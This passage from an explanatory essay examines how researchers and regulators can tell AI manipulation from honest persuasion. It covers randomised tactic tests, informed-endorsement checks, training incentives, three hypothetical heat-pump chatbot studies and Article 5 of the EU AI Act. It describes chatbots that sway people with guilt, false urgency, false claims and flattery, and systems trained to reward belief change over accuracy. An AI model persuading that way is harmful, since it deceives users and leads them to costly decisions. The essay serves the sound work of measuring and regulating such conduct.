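Researchers can choose questions with known answers, randomly assign which side the AI argues, and compare how far people move towards the AI's side when it is right and when it is wrong. Good reasons should usually be easier to find for the true side. If the AI moves people 12 points either way, it is influencing them regardless of the truth, and its users will on average be no better informed.

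The result matters most on Klenk's account, because it suggests that the AI's method of persuasion does not reliably reveal good reasons. It also has some bearing on whether the AI bypasses people's reasoning, but it can easily mislead there, because someone who knows little about a subject can't tell real evidence from invented evidence and may reason well from either. Equal shifts would then show that the AI deceived people when it was wrong, not that it bypassed their reasoning.

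The available evidence can also support the wrong answer. Before a scan, an honest doctor might have better evidence for the wrong diagnosis than for the right one. Conversely, an AI might shame every listener and still be more persuasive when arguing for the true side, because shame works best with a few facts behind it. Many political questions also have no agreed answer to compare with.

### Changing one tactic at a time

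Counting manipulative cues shows which tactics an AI used, but not how much they changed people's opinions. Researchers can measure that by randomly assigning the tactics. In the simplest design, one group hears facts, a second hears appeals to guilt, a third hears both and a fourth hears neither. Suppose their opinions shift by 9, 3, 12 and 0 points, respectively. Guilt then adds 3 points whether or not the AI also gives facts, so it accounts for a quarter of the 12-point shift.

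This is the most direct evidence for the accounts based on pressure and on bypassing reason, provided guilt is the only thing that changes. Telling an AI to use guilt may also make it livelier or wordier. In the Google DeepMind study, participants found the health chatbot more knowledgeable when it was instructed to use manipulative cues. A cleaner method is to write the guilt-inducing sentences in advance and insert them into otherwise identical replies, with neutral sentences of the same length for the other participants.

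If guilt adds nothing, the researchers have shown only that it did not cause the shift, not that the AI avoided manipulation.

Ratings taken during the conversation can show how people's beliefs change along the way. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people rate their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half barely moved, while the rest moved a lot early on and then partway back. The average shift can therefore be far from what almost anyone experienced. In a group of only 32, people moved less when the AI appealed to authority more, but the AI chose when to do so. This result could therefore have the same explanation as the apparent failure of guilt trips in Google DeepMind's data.

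### Asking people who know everything

Disclosure can test for manipulation defined as hidden influence, as long as researchers give the same warning about an honest persuader. But a warning during the persuasion attempt can put people on the defensive. A later test could measure their response when they are calmer.

A month after the conversation, researchers could give participants the transcript with every false claim marked, along with the instructions the AI was given, the important facts it left out and the best case for the other side. Participants would then say whether they still hold the belief and whether they accept the way the AI influenced them. Someone might still hold the belief but object to the influence, like a person who is glad to have stopped smoking but angry that a friend invented a cancer diagnosis to make it happen.

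If many people rejected the method, that would suggest manipulation on the accounts that emphasise pressure or a person's own better judgement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* supports a similar test, describing manipulation as leading people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of the influences on them.

However, people are unreliable judges of their own past. Some will defend a choice because they made it, and others will resent a harmless omission once a researcher points it out. The manipulation may also have changed the standards they use to judge it. For example, someone persuaded to distrust all doctors may later approve of the conversation that persuaded them. Comparing their answers with those of people who talked with an honest AI would address the first two problems, but not the third.

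### What the person gains or loses

Barnhill defines manipulation partly in terms of the person's own interests, so researchers need to be able to tell whether a choice was good for the person who made it. This is easy in a game with assigned values. In the role-playing experiment by Moore, Cooper and colleagues, listeners earned $1 each time they chose the best proposal for their role, but their bonuses averaged 9 cents. They did no worse than the bot would have done with the same information, but they seldom chose the proposal that was best given all nine facts.

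Outside a game, researchers could ask people about their goals beforehand and follow up on what happened, for example whether a new investment suited their retirement plans. On Barnhill's account, losses would point to manipulation only alongside evidence about the method of persuasion, since honest advice can also turn out badly.

### What the system is built to do

Noggle defines manipulation by what the persuader is trying to do, and Klenk by whether the persuader cares about giving good reasons. For an AI, the best evidence of either is its instructions and training. If a developer rewarded a model for every point of belief change but not for accuracy, the model is very close to Klenk's indifferent persuader.

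Training records are often secret, and developers' good intentions do not rule out manipulation. The European Commission points out that an AI can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, either from its training data or because those techniques earn approval from the people who rate its replies.

Researchers could test the finished system by having it talk with listeners who respond only to evidence, then with listeners who respond only to flattery. If the AI switches from evidence to flattery with the second group, it is choosing whatever works. If it keeps giving them evidence even though this fails to persuade them, something other than persuasive success constrains what it does.

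Simulated listeners would make this test cheap to run, but ordinary ones are poor substitutes for people. When Moore, Goodman and colleagues had a language model score listeners for how human they seemed, real people scored 80 out of 100 and an ordinary simulated listener scored 65. A simulation built to model changing beliefs scored as well as the real people. The test also shows only what a system would do if flattery worked, not what it does with real users.

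### Three studies that find the same shift

Three hypothetical studies test chatbots that discuss whether a heat pump would save a household money. An engineer has already worked out the right answer for each home. A coin toss decides whether the chatbot argues for or against the heat pump. In all three studies, people move 12 points further towards the chatbot's side than a control group does.

| Measurement | Study A | Study B | Study C |
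|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Claims rated accurate | 97% | 71% | 96% |
| Experts who called the overall picture fair | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Shift when the chatbot's side was right | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Shift when the chatbot's side was wrong | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| Shift with guilt and false urgency removed | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Shift when people knew its aim and methods | 11 | 3 | 8 |
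| Fully informed people who accepted its methods | 88% | 24% | 55% |
| Households that switched to a cheaper option | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| Households that switched to a dearer option | 3% | 18% | 9% |
| What its training rewarded | Accurate, relevant arguments | Belief change | Belief change, with a penalty for false claims |

Study A found rational persuasion. People changed their views five times as much when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, and removing pressure made no difference because the chatbot used hardly any. Telling people about its aim and methods reduced its effect by only 1 point. A critic could still object that a coin flip decided which side the chatbot argued for, but it evidently argued weakly for bad conclusions.

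In Study B the chatbot manipulated people. Removing guilt and false urgency cut its effect from 12 points to 5, and many of its claims were false. Disclosure cut the effect by 9 points, and general distrust of flagged chatbots can't easily explain that, since the same disclosure barely affected the honest chatbot in Study A. The 5 points that remained without guilt and false urgency may not come from honest persuasion, because that version kept the false claims.

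The strongest evidence against the chatbot in Study B is the 7-point drop when the pressure was removed, because participants were randomly assigned to encounter it. The other results are not independent evidence, since one false statistic about fuel prices could lower the accuracy score, create a misleading overall impression and lead a household to choose the more expensive option. Counting that statistic three times would exaggerate the case.

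Study C doesn't settle whether the chatbot manipulated people. Nearly all of its claims were accurate, and more households gained than lost. But the experts disagreed about whether it gave a fair picture, and the participants disagreed about whether its methods were acceptable. Removing the pressure reduced its effect by 2 points, which could be chance if the margin of error is 3 points. Its training rewarded belief change, which counts against it on Klenk's account, though the penalty for false claims shows some concern for how it persuades. On the trickery account, the answer depends on whether anyone meant its omissions to mislead.

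Averaging Study C's results into a manipulation score would be a mistake, because each bears on a different question. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden has no reason to let a good result for household bills cancel out a bad one for disclosure. It would be more useful for the researchers to put the missing facts back into the conversation and measure the shift again. If the shift fell from 12 points to 3, most of the effect depended on what the chatbot left out, but if it fell only to 11, the omissions hardly mattered.

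### A practical check: Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law has to separate manipulation from persuasion in practice. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. A 2026 amendment added two prohibitions to the Article but, according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, did not roll back anything already in force.

The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must also cause them, as a result, to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*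 that all of these conditions must be met together. The European Commission's guidelines on interpreting them are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what they mean.

Suppose a company has put the heat pump chatbot from Study B on the market, and a regulator knows only about the 12-point shift.

| What the regulator must ask | What the 12-point shift contributes | What else would help |
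|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot use a prohibited kind of technique? | Nothing | Fact-checks, transcripts, training records |
| Did the technique impair people's ability to make an informed decision? | Nothing | Quizzes on the key facts, disclosure, informed endorsement |
| Did people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken? | Some evidence that the conversation changed their views | Actual choices, with and without the technique |
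| Did this cause significant harm, or was it likely to? | Nothing | Effects on household finances |

The Article concerns decisions, and a shift on a scale is incomplete evidence even of a changed decision, because someone who goes from 40 to 52 may never buy anything. The Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique and its effect. An ordinary persuasion experiment links the effect only to the conversation as a whole, but an experiment that randomly adds or removes false urgency can link it to that technique.

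A small effect would not automatically clear the chatbot. The Article covers techniques whose objective is to distort behaviour as well as those that have that effect, and the Commission does not require the effects to have fully occurred if they are likely. But the distortion must be substantial, so once the regulator has identified a technique, effect size is relevant to the third question in the table.

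A large effect on decisions can also be lawful. Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, from being treated as harmful manipulation in themselves. A successful advertising campaign changes many people's decisions.

In another of the Commission's examples, a chatbot that occasionally makes things up may not count as using deceptive techniques, as long as its maker has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. A low accuracy score is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot uses such techniques. The Commission also notes that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions, so a high score is not enough to rule them out.

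The legal answer can differ from the philosophical one. In another example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Many philosophers would call that manipulation for a person's own good, but the Commission places it outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm.

Harm is also the condition that experiments are least able to test, because researchers cannot ethically let a chatbot ruin people's finances. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small losses and invented products. A regulator would have to combine results like theirs with complaints, sales records or medical evidence from actual users. No authority had announced any enforcement action under the EU AI Act's prohibitions when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reviewed their first year.

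### What the size of an effect is good for

The size of a persuasion effect is good evidence of whether an attempt to influence people succeeded. To show that a manipulative chatbot also changed people's beliefs or choices, researchers need an effect they can distinguish from zero. A precise estimate close to zero is useful too, because it puts an upper limit on how much harm the chatbot could have done through the outcome it was trying to bring about.

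Once other evidence has established manipulation, effect size also helps show how serious it is, but only the part of the effect that the manipulation caused is relevant. In Study B, guilt and false urgency accounted for 7 of the 12 points, so an estimate of the damage those tactics did should start from 7.

The number of people matters as much as the effect on each one. Suppose false urgency raises the share of households that sign a bad contract from 10% to 13%, and each contract costs the household £900. Among a million households, that means 30,000 extra contracts and a loss of £27 million. A chatbot with three times the effect but only a thousand users would produce 90 extra contracts and a loss of £81,000. Akbulut and colleagues warn that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, and the European Commission considers the number of people affected when judging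 whether harm is significant.
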